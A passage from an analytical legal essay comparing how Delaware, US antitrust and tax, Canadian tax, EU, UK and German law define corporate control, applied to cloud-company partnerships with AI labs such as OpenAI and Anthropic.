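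The court unanimously rejected both arguments on 27 February 2026 (*Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*, 2026), although academics had raised the point about the Court of Chancery's powers while the bill was under debate. Bookout, Micheletti and colleagues summarise the reasoning in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*. The Court of Chancery still hears these claims, and the statute only changes how it reviews them and what relief it can give when a company has followed the approval steps. The justices doubted that Rutledge had any property right in the law staying as it was, and found that the legislature had satisfied due process even if he had one.

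Because Clearway's seller held a majority of the votes, the justices did not need to apply the one-third threshold or say what managerial authority means. Both questions would arise if a cloud provider held 35% of a lab's votes and had a contract to run all its data centres, and it is not obvious that running data centres amounts to running the business.

### Merger filings and Canadian tax

The US premerger notification rules use an even simpler definition. Companies must report large acquisitions to the federal antitrust authorities before completing them, and the definition of control helps determine which companies count as one party. Under the FTC's rule, a person controls a corporation by holding 50% or more of its outstanding voting securities, or by having the contractual power "presently to designate" half or more of its directors. Two companies that each hold 50% of a third company's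 voting securities therefore both control it. A person controls an entity without voting securities, such as many partnerships, by having a right to at least half of its profits, or to at least half of its assets if it dissolves.

Where different classes of stock elect different directors, the calculation weights each class by the share of the board it elects. A letter to FTC staff describes a company with two series of common stock, one electing four-fifths of the board and the other one-fifth. Someone with 46.2% of the larger series has 46.2% × 4/5, or about 37%, of the voting securities. Two holders split the smaller series equally, so each has 50% × 1/5, or 10%. The writer leaves stock options out of the count and concludes that nobody controls the company. By the same arithmetic, stock that elects no directors adds nothing to a holder's percentage, however much of the company's value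 it represents.

The right to name directors can, however, combine with votes to give control. FTC staff (1999) agreed that a man who held a third of a company's votes and could name one of its three directors controlled it, even though neither right would have been enough alone. Power over operations does not appear to add to votes in this way. In another letter to the FTC, the writer reasoned that a man with 20% of a subsidiary's stock and "substantial control" over its operations did not control it under the rules, because he had neither enough stock nor the right to name a majority of the board.

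Canadian tax law is more detailed about which documents count. In *Duha Printers (Western) Ltd. v. Canada* (1998), a profitable printing company wanted to use the past losses of a company it had merged with. Canadian law restricts the use of such losses once someone new acquires control of the company that made them. The loss-making company's owner had first taken a majority of the votes in the printing company, which then bought the loss-making company from that owner. If the owner controlled the printing company, control of the loss-making company had never changed hands. The tax authorities argued that a shareholders' agreement had left the owner without control of the printing company.

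The Supreme Court of Canada held that control here meant legal control, which belongs to whoever has enough votes to elect a majority of the board. To decide who that is, a court should look at the company statute, the share register and the company's constitution, including any limits there on the board's power to manage. Ordinary contracts do not count, however much they constrain the company in practice. The court made an exception for the unanimous shareholder agreement, by which all the shareholders of a Canadian company can take powers away from its directors. The court treated such an agreement as part of the constitution because it changes who governs the company. The agreement in the case was of this kind, but the owner could still elect the board, so the printing company could use the losses.

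The distinction matters for a lab because the same promise can be relevant to legal control in one agreement and irrelevant in another. A Canadian lab's promise in a supply contract to use only one provider's cloud does not affect legal control. But if its shareholders unanimously agree to take the choice of cloud provider away from the directors, a court must at least consider whether the directors still run the company.

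### Buying the substance and avoiding the label

One objection to this view is that people can see how to get around a clear line. An investor that wants power over a lab without the duties of a controlling stockholder could buy 33% of the votes and sign a contract to run the lab's daily operations. It could also get a veto over the budget and an exit fee larger than the lab's cash. The directors would remain formally free to refuse it anything. Because 33% is just under a third, a Delaware court may not rely on this combination to treat the investor as a controlling stockholder. One more percentage point would hardly change the lab's freedom, but the court could then consider whether the investor's votes and management role together amounted to control.

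Judges have sometimes looked beyond formal control. In *Basho* (2018), decided before Delaware had its threshold, the Court of Chancery found control where an investor had used its vetoes to cut a company off from other funding. In *Deans Knight* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada kept the *Duha* test but denied a company the use of its tax losses under a general rule against tax avoidance.

Defenders of the formal view can reply that corporate law has other ways to address this kind of influence. Directors owe duties even when there is no controlling stockholder, and a plaintiff can show that they were too close to the investor to judge a deal fairly. The plaintiffs in *KKR Financial* tried this, and Bouchard considered each of the twelve directors. Two were KKR employees who had not voted. He thought two others might lack independence, one of them the dean of a business school to which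 a founder of KKR had recently given $100 million. He accepted the other eight as independent, so they formed a majority of the board. The Delaware Code also still allows claims against anyone who knowingly helps directors breach their duties.

This reply was stronger in 2014 than it is now. Under the 2025 statute, if a listed company's board finds that a director meets the stock exchange's independence criteria, including independence from any controlling stockholder involved in the deal, courts must presume that the director is disinterested unless the plaintiff brings substantial and specific facts to the contrary. Nomination by an interested party is not enough by itself to overcome that presumption. The legislature narrowed both the definition of a controller and the main alternative to it.

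Another reply is that an investor who avoids being classed as a controller gives up real power. Microsoft could not stop OpenAI's board from dismissing Sam Altman in 2023, whereas a majority stockholder with the usual rights could have replaced the directors. But Altman returned quickly after Microsoft offered to hire him and his staff, which is evidence that a partner can achieve a lot without votes.

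A company's freedom to break a contract depends on how much it would cost to do so. KKR Financial's exit fee was more than the cash it held, but only about a tenth of what KKR paid for the company. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon is more than three years of revenue at the early 2026 rate. Anthropic could probably raise that much by selling stock, but a smaller lab with a proportionate commitment might be unable to exit.

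Bouchard's point about notice is the best answer to the objection in a dispute between a company and its own stockholders. If the public documents describe a restrictive contract, buyers can pay less for the shares or stay away, and they have little ground to complain later. The point does not apply to those who never agreed to the contract, such as a tax authority or the customers of a cloud provider's rivals, who did not buy shares at a discount. Those customers may lose access to a lab's models because of terms they had no part in negotiating.

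## The view that control means power over strategy, whatever its legal form

For those customers, it makes no difference whether a cloud company got its power over a lab from shares or from a contract. On a second view of control, it should make no difference to the law either, because whoever can decide a company's strategy controls it. EU merger law comes close to this view, as do US transfer-pricing rules and one of Canada's two tax tests.

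Suppose two cloud companies each want to keep a lab's models off other clouds. The first buys 60% of the votes and replaces the board, and the new directors stop licensing the models elsewhere. The second buys no shares but signs a fifteen-year contract under which it approves the lab's budget, picks its chief executive and hosts all its models. Customers of other clouds lose access either way, but if control depends only on votes and board seats, only the first company has it.

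The contract is also cheaper. If the lab is worth $50 billion, a 60% stake costs at least $30 billion, while the second company pays only legal fees and whatever the lab charges for its consent. A law that counts only shares gives companies a reason to use contracts instead, and companies with the best legal advice benefit most.

People who hold this view need a way to distinguish contracts that hand over the power to set a company's strategy from contracts that only limit its choices. EU officials have written the most detailed guidance on this distinction.

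### The EU definition

Under the EU Merger Regulation, decisive influence can come from "rights, contracts or any other means". The European Commission considers these means separately or in combination, and takes account of facts as well as legal rights. A minority stake, a supply contract and a loan might therefore together give control, even if none would alone.

The power must concern strategic decisions, such as the budget, the business plan and the choice of senior managers, but it need not extend to the day-to-day running of the company. A shareholder can acquire it without doing anything. For example, if two shareholders can each block the business plan and one of them leaves, the other may become the sole controller. If a company holds shares merely as a vehicle for someone else who decides how to vote them, the Commission treats that other person as having control.

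The Commission accepts that a contract can give control to someone who owns no shares, but only if it gives them much the same control over the company's management and resources as buying its shares or assets would. The contract must also last a very long time, ordinarily with no right for the company to end it early. One example is the German *Beherrschungsvertrag*, or domination agreement, by which a company puts its management under another company's direction. Another is the lease of a whole business, where the owner keeps the property and the tenant runs the business.

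The contract must be long because EU merger review covers only lasting changes of control, the kind that alter the structure of a market. In a 2005 case about the Le Méridien hotels, the Commission accepted management agreements of 10 to 15 years as long enough, but not a three-year period. It has also accepted an eight-year business lease. A contract with an end date can still give control if the parties can renew it or if its period is long enough.

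Many important contracts do not meet these conditions. A franchise does not usually confer control, because the franchisee normally runs its business on its own account, even if the franchisor owns essential parts of it. Ordinary outsourcing does not confer control either. If a bank hires a specialist to run its computers, the specialist has a service contract. But if the bank also transfers its data centre and technical staff, and the specialist can soon use them to serve other customers, the specialist has acquired a business.

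Microsoft's 2023 technology agreement with OpenAI was to last about eight years, which may have been long enough to count as control by contract. But it probably didn't give Microsoft control over OpenAI's management, because OpenAI still ran its own research and operations. The licence is a closer question. The Commission can treat an exclusive licence as the acquisition of a business if the licence transfers the activity that earns the revenue, but OpenAI kept identical rights for itself and went on selling ChatGPT. Since April 2026 the licence has been non-exclusive, and the Commission does not regard a non-exclusive licence as a business on its own.

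### The American and Canadian tax tests

Companies under common control can move profits between them by setting the prices they charge each other. Suppose an American lab pays a foreign affiliate $10 billion for compute that an independent supplier would sell for $8 billion. The extra $2 billion reduces the lab's taxable profit in the United States. Section 482 of the US tax code lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) recalculate the lab's income as if it had paid $8 billion, but only if the same interests own or control both companies.

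The regulation defines control for this purpose very broadly. Its text in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations covers any kind of control, direct or indirect, "whether legally enforceable or not", including control by people who act together. The reality of the control is decisive, not its form. Arbitrary shifting of income or deductions creates a presumption of control.

The courts had already taken this approach in *Charles Town* (1967). Two brothers who owned a steel company set up another company to buy a racetrack. They owned only 2% of the new company and their cousin owned the rest, but the brothers were its main officers and held most of the board seats. The steel company lent the racetrack money and took 90% of its net profits. The court agreed with the tax authorities that the brothers controlled both companies, because they made all the major decisions about how to divide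 the income.

The IRS's *Common Ownership or Control Under IRC 482* (2017), a training document without legal force, has two examples that resemble AI partnerships. A company that owns half of a joint venture may control it in practice if it provides all the venture's debt finance, or if it supplies essential components under an exclusive contract. Whether it does depends on how much it owns and how large the transaction is relative to the venture's business. Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic are far below the 50% in these examples.

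Owners can also control a company jointly. In *B. Forman* (1972), two unrelated companies each owned half of a third and made it equal interest-free loans. The court found that they controlled it by acting in concert and upheld the IRS's decision to tax them on the interest they had not charged. Such a finding is less likely if the owners have clearly opposed interests, as Amazon and Google do when they compete to sell cloud services to Anthropic.

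A finding of control under section 482 has fairly mild consequences. If the companies already trade at the prices unrelated companies would agree on, the IRS has nothing to correct. A broad definition of control therefore does limited harm to companies that comply, although they may have to spend money proving that they do.

Canada applies legal control to some tax rules and a broader factual test to others. According to the law firm Minden Gross, the factual test was introduced in 1988 with the phrase "controlled directly or indirectly in any manner whatsoever". The tax authorities use it to help determine which companies are associated. A person meets the test by having a direct or indirect influence that, if exercised, would result in control in fact.

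Judges later narrowed the test. In *Silicon Graphics*, the Federal Court of Appeal required a clear right and ability to change the board or its powers significantly, or to influence very directly the shareholders who could otherwise elect the board. In 2016 the court went further in *McGillivray Restaurant Ltd. v. Canada*, refusing to consider any factor that did not include a legally enforceable right to change the board or influence shareholders in these ways. Running a company's operations was not enough, because the law referred to control of the corporation, not of its business.

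In 2017 Parliament overrode *McGillivray* and required courts to consider all relevant factors, as International Tax Review's *Canada* explains. Someone who runs a company's operations without an enforceable right over its board may therefore have factual control again. But the Act exempts arm's-length partners whose influence comes only from an agreement such as a licence, supply or management contract.

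The Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act* (1985) also has a rule based on value. When the authorities decide whether two companies are associated, they treat anyone who owns more than half of a company's shares by value as controlling it, and they value all the shares as if none carried votes. Someone who holds non-voting shares worth 60% of the total therefore controls the company for this purpose.

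### *Deans Knight* and the functional equivalent of control

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023) concerned a rule that uses the narrower test, legal control. Forbes Medi-Tech, a drug company in financial trouble, had about C$90 million of unused losses, research spending and tax credits, but no income to set them against. As in *Duha*, a change of legal control would restrict their use unless the company continued the same or a similar business.

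Forbes found a partner in Matco, a venture capital company. In 2008 they arranged a deal in several steps:

1. Forbes moved its assets and liabilities into a new parent company, Newco. Canadian Accountant explains that Newco then carried on the drug research and owned all the shares of Forbes, which was left with little but its tax losses.
2. Matco paid $3 million for a debenture, a form of debt. According to York University's *The GAAR applied* (2023), Matco could convert it into 35% of Forbes's voting shares and all of its non-voting shares, together 79% of the equity.
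3. Matco undertook to find a new business for Forbes, which would raise money for it by selling shares to the public. It promised Newco at least $800,000 for its remaining shares, whether or not an opportunity turned up. If Newco rejected the opportunity that Matco proposed, it lost the guarantee.
4. Until then, Forbes and Newco needed Matco's consent for ordinary steps such as signing contracts, issuing shares, paying dividends and borrowing, except where the agreement itself required them.

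About eight months later Matco found a fund manager, Deans Knight Capital Management. Forbes took the name Deans Knight, raised $100 million from the public and invested it in high-yield debt. Law360's *Supreme Court of Canada upholds taxman's GAAR crackdown* reports that the company claimed nearly $65 million of the old losses and credits between 2009 and 2012.

Legal control never passed to Matco. Conversion gave it 35% of the votes and left Newco with 65%, although Newco's shares were only about a fifth of the equity. Newco sold those shares to Matco only after the public offering, when new shareholders had diluted them. If Matco had bought them earlier, it would have held all the votes. The parties also had to avoid a unanimous shareholder agreement, which the court had treated in *Duha* as part of a company's constitution. Restrictions like Matco's on the board's powers would normally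 need such an agreement, which would have transferred legal control. An extra step in the deal, which the court called a circuit breaker, prevented that transfer.

The tax authorities relied on the general anti-avoidance rule, which requires a court to decide whether there was a tax benefit, whether the taxpayer got it through an avoidance transaction, and whether that transaction was abusive. The Tax Court found a benefit and avoidance but no abuse. The Federal Court of Appeal found abuse, and the Supreme Court upheld its decision seven to one.

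Justice Rowe, writing for the majority, reasoned that Parliament restricted the use of old losses to stop unrelated people from taking over a company and deducting its losses from another business's income. That had happened here. Deans Knight had new assets, new shareholders and a new business, and only the tax losses connected it to Forbes.

Rowe found that Matco had achieved the functional equivalent of acquiring control. Its contract let it select the directors and severely restricted what the board could do. Matco also took much of the financial benefit, while Newco, the majority shareholder on paper, lost every core right that its shares would ordinarily have carried. Forbes could still refuse the business that Matco chose, but Rowe thought this freedom was illusory because Forbes could do nothing except study and accept the proposal, and refusing it would have had severe consequences.

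Justice Côté dissented because she thought Parliament had deliberately chosen legal control as the test. If Parliament leaves an obvious gap in a detailed anti-avoidance rule, she reasoned, it probably means to, and using the gap is not abuse. She also objected to treating the investment agreement like part of the company's constitution, because courts enforce contracts and constitutions in very different ways. In her view, the majority had replaced a clear test with case-by-case discretion.

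The company had already paid its disputed tax of about $21.6 million in 2014, according to Deans Knight Income Corporation (2023), and it forfeited the money. Matco's investment and guarantee totaled $3.8 million, so the deal offered a large return to anyone who could prevent a transfer of legal control.

The majority still described the *Duha* test as a clearer benchmark for the many deals that have nothing to do with avoiding tax, so ordinary contracts do not now count as legal control in Canada. But the majority and Côté disagreed about whether a company's freedom to refuse its partner means anything when refusing is very expensive, a question that matters well beyond tax. The majority was more convincing about Forbes, which had given up its old business and could not start another without Matco. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have large businesses of their own and choose what to research,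 and no partner has had the power to confine them to a single project.

### Applying this view to AI partnerships

In 2026 two American law professors proposed a way to bring contractual control into merger review. Premerger reporting lets the US authorities stop a harmful acquisition in advance. If a company gets the same power by contract, the authorities can usually act only later, under the laws on restrictive agreements and monopolies. The professors point out that US officials already treat mergers and contracts as substitutes when merging companies claim that a deal will save money. Officials disregard any savings that the companies could have achieved by contract.

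Supporters of this view draw on agency law, which covers people and companies that act on someone else's behalf. In *Jenson Farms v. Cargill*, the grain trader Cargill lent money to Warren Seed & Grain and bought grain from it. Cargill had a right of first refusal over Warren's grain, and Warren needed Cargill's approval to pay a dividend, guarantee another firm's debts or spend more than $5,000 on improvements. Cargill gradually took over more decisions. When Warren collapsed, it owed Cargill $3.6 million and the suing creditors $2 million. The court found that Cargill had gained *de facto* control of Warren and was responsible for its debts to those creditors.

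The professors list five signs of contractual control. The table applies them to the two largest AI partnerships, using the terms described earlier.

| Sign of control | OpenAI with Microsoft in 2023 | Anthropic with Amazon or Google in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The contract accounts for nearly all the company's business and returns | No; OpenAI also sold its own products | No; Anthropic sells directly and through three clouds |
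| Losing the contract would critically endanger the company | Probably; Azure hosted all its models | Less likely; it uses several providers |
| The company depends on its partner for money, management or product development | Yes for money and compute, no for management | Partly; several partners supply money and compute |
| The contract largely dictates the company's operations | Partly; it settled where OpenAI ran its models, not what it built | Mostly no; it sets minimum spending |
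| The contract limits the company's choice of other partners | Yes; the cloud and licence terms were exclusive | No |

OpenAI in 2023 showed more of the five signs than Anthropic does now, but not all of them. The professors would not make control unlawful by itself. They would let a court undo a contract only if the controlling company used its power to harm competition.

The proposal would also require companies to report some contracts in advance, but only if the partner has market power and the contract is important enough to appear in a securities filing. The suggested thresholds also include a high minimum value and a minimum length of five years. Anthropic disclosed its cloud commitments to Amazon and Google in its prospectus, and they would meet the length requirement. Whether Amazon and Google would have to report them would depend largely on whether each has market power. Congress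 would have to amend two statutes before any of this could happen.

The professors' definition of control doesn't fit with their proposal for reporting contracts in advance. They define the necessary degree of control as whatever allows a company to produce anticompetitive results, and they would look for control after seeing the harm. But advance reporting is meant to allow action before any harm occurs, so an official reviewing a new contract would need a definition that does not depend on what happens later. The five signs are better suited to this than the causal test.

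Groza and Oudin are more doubtful about using merger law in this way. They write about the EU, where the definition of control already covers contracts. In *Sollac/Bamesa*, the Commission found that a shareholder with 30% had control because it supplied key inputs and was a major company in the industry. They use such cases to work out why the Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for computing, and many commentators thought Microsoft had helped bring back Sam Altman. But Microsoft's large stake in the for-profit arm came without governance rights, and its non-voting board observer could hardly control the board.

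They accept that regulators could plausibly treat these partnerships as mergers but think this might stretch the law too far. A lab that trades with its partner as a separate business keeps more of the reward for its own work than a division of the partner would, so it has a stronger incentive to innovate. Classing these partnerships as mergers might discourage the arrangement that preserves this incentive.

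### Uncertainty, hindsight and important suppliers

A common objection to this view is that companies cannot tell in advance who has control. The Federal Court of Appeal cited consistency, predictability and fairness as reasons for its ruling in *McGillivray*. Bennett Jones' *Federal Court of Appeal Clarifies Test for De Facto Control* welcomed the ruling because earlier courts had considered various ambiguous facts about a company's management and finances, which made even simple deals hard to plan.

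Officials can reduce this uncertainty by publishing standards, as the European Commission has done. They can also combine a clear test with a general anti-avoidance rule, as Canada does. The majority in *Deans Knight* stressed that abuse must be clear before a court may apply that rule, so most companies can rely on the ordinary test. Neither approach helps a company with a borderline contract.

The two professors add that European and British authorities rarely find control through contracts, and take this as evidence that a broad test would not burden business much. The evidence is weak, since findings may be rare because the test catches only extreme cases or because contractual control is hard to prove. The number of cases also doesn't show how much companies spend on legal advice to avoid them.

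Another objection is that a partner's contracts look more powerful once it has got its way than they did at signing. For example, if OpenAI's directors had refused to take Altman back, Microsoft's contracts would have been the same, but people might now cite them as proof that Microsoft lacked control. Much of the pressure on the board to reinstate him also came from OpenAI's staff, not from any contract.

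The EU and the US tax authorities have a partial answer: they judge the power itself, not how events turned out. The IRS, for example, considers who had control when the parties agreed to a transaction. Officials must still predict how a company would behave under pressure, and they will naturally look at what it did the last time.

The most serious objection to this view is that it could make every important supplier a controller. A lab may buy nearly all its chips from one manufacturer and be unable to train a model without them. If dependence amounted to control, the manufacturer would control the lab, and perhaps the lab's competitors too. The EU conditions avoid this result, because the manufacturer has no power over the lab's management and a supply contract is rarely enough by itself.

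The professors rely mainly on a test of market power to exclude ordinary suppliers. That test would exclude most contracts, but probably not those of a dominant chipmaker, whose customers have few alternatives. Officials would then have to decide whether the chipmaker's terms gave it power over its customers' strategy or only a strong bargaining position. If officials must also prove market power and harm to competition, it is not obvious why they should have to decide whether the chipmaker has control.

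## The view that review should not depend on control

Several laws already let officials examine a deal without finding that the investor controls the company. Some use a lower threshold than control, such as influence over the company's policy or access to its technical secrets. Others have no such threshold, and officials ask only whether a purchase or contract harms competition. People who favour either approach think officials should not have had to decide whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, because a partnership can weaken competition without one company controlling the other.

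### Material influence in the United Kingdom

The CMA can review a deal that gives an investor only material influence, the lowest of the UK's three levels of control, if the business it buys into is large enough or the deal creates or increases a large share of supply in the UK, usually 25%.

An investor can have material influence over a company without a majority of the votes or a veto over the budget. According to the law firm Ashurst, the CMA's 2025 draft guidance listed several signs of such influence, including the power to block shareholders' special resolutions, a right to appoint directors, and other agreements that leave the company dependent on the investor when it makes commercial decisions. The investor need not have used its influence or have any say in daily operations.

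A special resolution needs 75% of the votes cast, so someone with more than 25% of the votes can always block one. The CMA has confirmed that a smaller holding is unlikely to give material influence without other factors, but low attendance can be one of them. In 2006 the broadcaster BSkyB bought 17.9% of its competitor ITV. The UK authorities found material influence, partly because so few other shareholders voted that BSkyB could probably block special resolutions. A 17.9% stake carries more than a quarter of the votes cast whenever turnout is below about 72%. Ministers ordered BSkyB to cut its stake below 7.5%.

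Each step up to a higher level of control is a new event that the CMA can review. Suppose a cloud company gains material influence over a lab in 2027 by buying a 20% stake that comes with a board seat. It gains factual control through new contracts in 2029 and buys a majority of the votes in 2031. The CMA can review the relationship all three times, but each time it ordinarily has only four months to open an in-depth investigation, counted from the change or, if later, from when the facts become public.

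Changes within a level do not start a new review period. In 2028 the same investor could double its cloud contract, place engineers in the lab and get access to its research plans, and the CMA would have no new event to review unless these changes gave the investor factual control. The low threshold therefore helps most if officials act while the lab is still small, which the CMA did not do in OpenAI's case.

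### The UK's stalled reform

Lawyers have criticised the material-influence test as too broad and too vague. In May 2025 the UK government told the CMA to treat economic growth as an overriding national priority, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Launches Consultation Overhauling The CMA's Competition Regime*. The CMA published clearer guidance that October without needing a change in the law.

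The government went further in January 2026 and proposed a closed list of factors for the CMA to consider. Mondaq's *UK Antitrust Regime Set For Further Reform As Government Pushes Growth Agenda* gives the list, which would have applied to factual control as well:

- a shareholding or share of the votes above a threshold, such as 15%, or a smaller one in combination with other factors
- seats on the board or rights to appoint directors
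- special voting rights or vetoes over strategic decisions
- access to confidential strategic information
- commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements

Supporters wanted companies to be able to tell in advance whether the CMA could review a deal. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb argued that the CMA had stretched its tests to reach deals with little connection to the UK, and that this had reduced businesses' confidence in the system. It thought the proposals should have gone further. In an earlier consultation, the law firm Clifford Chance had asked the CMA to explain how convertible notes and non-voting shares, which Google and Amazon acquired in Anthropic, could contribute to material influence. The CMA's *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* supported the "vast majority" of the government's wider package.

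The consumer group Which? (2026) replied that several proposals in the package lacked evidence, though the summary of its response did not single out this one. According to Solicitors Journal's *Merger reform signals procedural shift, not enforcement retreat*, the list was likely to make the CMA's powers more predictable but unlikely to make the CMA less willing to intervene.

A closed list can also help companies design deals that fall outside it. This list would probably have made little difference to AI partnerships, however, because it includes "commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements", which covers nearly every contract between a cloud company and a lab. It would not have given investors much certainty or prevented the CMA from considering compute contracts or licences.

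The government announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech of May 2026 but now seems to have set it aside. Travers Smith's *UK Competition Reform Not A Priority For Burnham* (10 November 2026) cites government sources who say the new prime minister has other priorities. The firm thinks the bill is unlikely to proceed in the short or medium term, so the existing test remains in force.

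### Germany's influence test and US foreign-investment review

German competition law treats a transaction as a merger if the buyer gains control of a company or reaches 25% or 50% of its capital or votes, even if the buyer gets no power from the stake. It also covers any other link that gives one company competitively significant influence over another. Officials use this last category for stakes below 25% that come with other rights, such as a board seat or access to information, and so put the holder in a position similar to that of a 25% shareholder.

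Under the German test, influence generally has to come through a corporate link such as a shareholding. A cloud company that buys 15% of a lab and appoints one of the lab's directors might need approval, but one that only hosts the lab's models probably would not. The German test is therefore narrower than the British one when a lab depends on a supplier that holds few or none of its shares.

Companies can choose whether to notify the CMA of a merger, but in Germany they must notify a qualifying deal and wait for clearance. A deal qualifies only if it also meets thresholds for turnover or value and has a sufficient connection with Germany, so a low threshold for influence does not subject every investment to review. Vaithyanathan (2026) reports in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure* that the German authority found Microsoft's cooperation with OpenAI to be outside merger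 control.

US foreign-investment review has a still lower threshold. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments led by the Treasury, examines whether foreign investments threaten national security. Since Congress widened its powers in 2018, it can review some investments that give no control at all. The American business must deal in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and the investment must give the foreign investor at least one of three things:

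- access to important technical information that is not public
- a seat on the board, an observer seat, or a right to nominate someone to the board
- involvement in substantive decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data, other than by voting shares

Review does not depend on the size of the stake. A foreign fund that buys 1% of such a business and sends an observer to its board can face review, while one that buys 5% and receives only financial accounts may not. Information about a company's financial performance does not count as technical information.

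This threshold suits its purpose because a foreign government could benefit from a lab's secrets without any say in the lab's decisions. Competition officials have a similar worry when a cloud company that sells its own models can see a partner's research. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft are American, so the committee's rules on foreign investors do not apply to their stakes in American labs. Merger law could adopt a similar test, but only for investors that compete with the company they invest in. Venture funds often ask for observer seats, so a broader test would require officials to review many small investments that pose no threat to competition.

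### Partial stakes and shared directors in US antitrust law

Section 7 of the Clayton Act applies without any finding of control and sets no minimum stake. It exempts people who buy stock solely as an investment and do not use it to lessen competition.

The US Supreme Court applied the section to a minority stake in 1957. The chemical company du Pont owned 23% of General Motors and sold it paint and fabrics. The Court found that the shareholding had helped du Pont win this business at the expense of other suppliers. A cloud company that holds a stake in a lab and sells it compute is in a similar position. Du Pont had bought the stock between 1917 and 1919, and the government did not sue until 1949. The Court held that the government could act whenever an acquisition threatened to harm competition, so American officials do not face the CMA's four-month limit.

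The 2023 merger guidelines from the FTC and the Justice Department describe three ways a partial stake can harm competition. The investor may influence the company, learn sensitive information, or compete less hard because it shares in the company's profits. The third can happen even if the investor has no votes. Suppose Google raises the price of Gemini and a customer moves to Claude, which earns Anthropic $100 of profit. Google owns 13.4% of Anthropic, so about $13 of that profit is in effect Google's, and the price rise costs Google a little less than it otherwise would. Whether this matters depends on how many of the customers leaving Gemini would choose Claude over other models.

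Officials still have to learn about a deal and prove that it is likely to harm competition, and the premerger notification rules cover fewer deals than section 7. Weber and Levesque explain in *Cloud service-AI partnerships* why nobody reported the original AI investments. Microsoft's stake did not amount to control under the reporting rules, and OpenAI was exempt as a non-profit. Amazon and Google held convertible notes, which did not require a report until they converted. A 2021 study that the FTC staff describe found that five large technology companies made 616 acquisitions between 2010 and 2019 without being required to report them.

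Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations above a certain size, with exceptions where their competing sales are small. The government does not have to show that the arrangement caused harm. American officials also object when one company sends different representatives to two competitors' boards.

The section's text covers directors and officers, not board observers, and it applies only if the two companies compete. The FTC staff point out that one person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years. This was Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in March 2023. The staff did not say whether this broke the law, which would depend on when the two companies began to compete.

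### Rules on contracts and dominant companies

Competition law also covers contracts that involve no investment. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, unless their benefits justify them, and Article 102 prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. Sections 1 and 2 of the Sherman Act contain similar prohibitions in the US, and the UK has its own versions of the EU rules.

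An exclusive supply contract is lawful in most cases. The EU generally exempts one if neither company has more than 30% of the relevant market and the customer's commitment lasts no more than five years. A commitment counts as exclusive for this purpose if the customer must buy more than 80% of its needs from the supplier. The exemption would ordinarily cover a lab's promise to buy 90% of its compute for four years from a cloud company with 20% of the market. If the promise lasted ten years or the cloud company had 40% of the market, the companies would have to judge whether the contract harms competition and whether its benefits outweigh the harm.

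American lawyers apply a similar idea to collaborations between competitors. In PYMNTS's *Regulators Target the Fine Print Behind AI Power Plays*, Minna Naranjo and Rishi Satia of the law firm Morgan Lewis explain that a restriction is easier to defend if the collaboration reasonably needs it to achieve a legitimate aim. They advise companies to limit exclusivity to particular products or periods and to tie it to specific investments or performance. Satia warns that a restriction justified at the start can become hard to justify later. A merger authority, by contrast, usually judges a deal only once, when it happens.

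In *Towercast* (2023), the EU's highest court held that a national authority may use Article 102, which prohibits abuse of dominance, against a dominant company's acquisition that no authority had reviewed under merger law. The ruling does not help against a company that becomes dominant only after the acquisition.

Authorities have recently used conduct rules against large AI companies, though the cases that Vaithyanathan describes concern access to platforms and content, not stakes in labs. In January 2026 Brazil ordered Meta to suspend new WhatsApp terms that could exclude competing AI providers, and in June the European Commission ordered the company to restore free access for competing AI assistants. Italy and Türkiye issued similar orders. In 2025 the Commission also opened a case into Google's use of publishers' and YouTube content for AI.

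Another option is to set rules in advance for particular companies. The EU's Digital Markets Act does this for designated platforms, but does not address the minority stakes or compute agreements through which a lab may come to depend on one of them. Under a 2024 statute, the CMA can designate companies as having strategic market status in a digital activity. Macfarlanes thought in 2025 that the CMA was unlikely to use this power on AI models soon but might use it on cloud services. It also thought the power could allow more flexible solutions than merger review.

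The table applies these rules to a hypothetical cloud company that sells its own AI model. The company holds a 10% non-voting stake in an AI lab, sends an observer to the lab's board, sees the lab's technical work and has a seven-year contract to supply all the lab's compute.

| Rule | Can officials act? |
|---|---|
| Material influence (UK) | Possibly; the stake is weak evidence by itself, but the CMA can weigh it with the other rights |
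| Competitively significant influence (Germany) | Less likely, because the stake carries no votes and the supply contract adds little |
| Foreign-investment review (US) | Yes, if the cloud company is foreign and the lab works in a covered field |
| Section 7 (US) | Yes, if the purchase of stock may substantially lessen competition |
| Section 8 (US) | Probably not, because an observer is neither a director nor an officer |
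| Restrictive agreements (EU) | Yes; the contract is too long for the general exemption |

### What the FTC staff found

The FTC has examined AI partnerships without having to show that anyone had control. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide documents, using a power that does not require suspicion of wrongdoing. It asked for the agreements, the reasons for them and their effect on decisions such as product releases, as well as analyses of competition and anything the companies had told other governments. The companies supplied information until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings in January 2025.

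Some of the terms they found affected decisions that the developers might otherwise have made alone. At least one partnership gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. In at least one case, the developer effectively could not release a new model through its own API before offering it on its partner's cloud, or attract customers to its own API by selling substantially better models there.

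The internal documents also show that at least one cloud company saw its partnership as a "bridge" to learning how to build frontier models itself. Executives at one cloud company agreed that it made little sense to spend money on its own generative AI as well as on its partner's. If that company would otherwise have built a competing model, the partnership may have left customers with one fewer model to choose from, whether or not it gave anyone control. But one comment at a meeting does not establish what the company would have done, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all developed their own models.

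The staff identified three risks to watch, including that cloud companies might favour their partners when compute was scarce. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing power but could not commit to long contracts. This might have happened even without the partnerships, because chips were in short supply everywhere.

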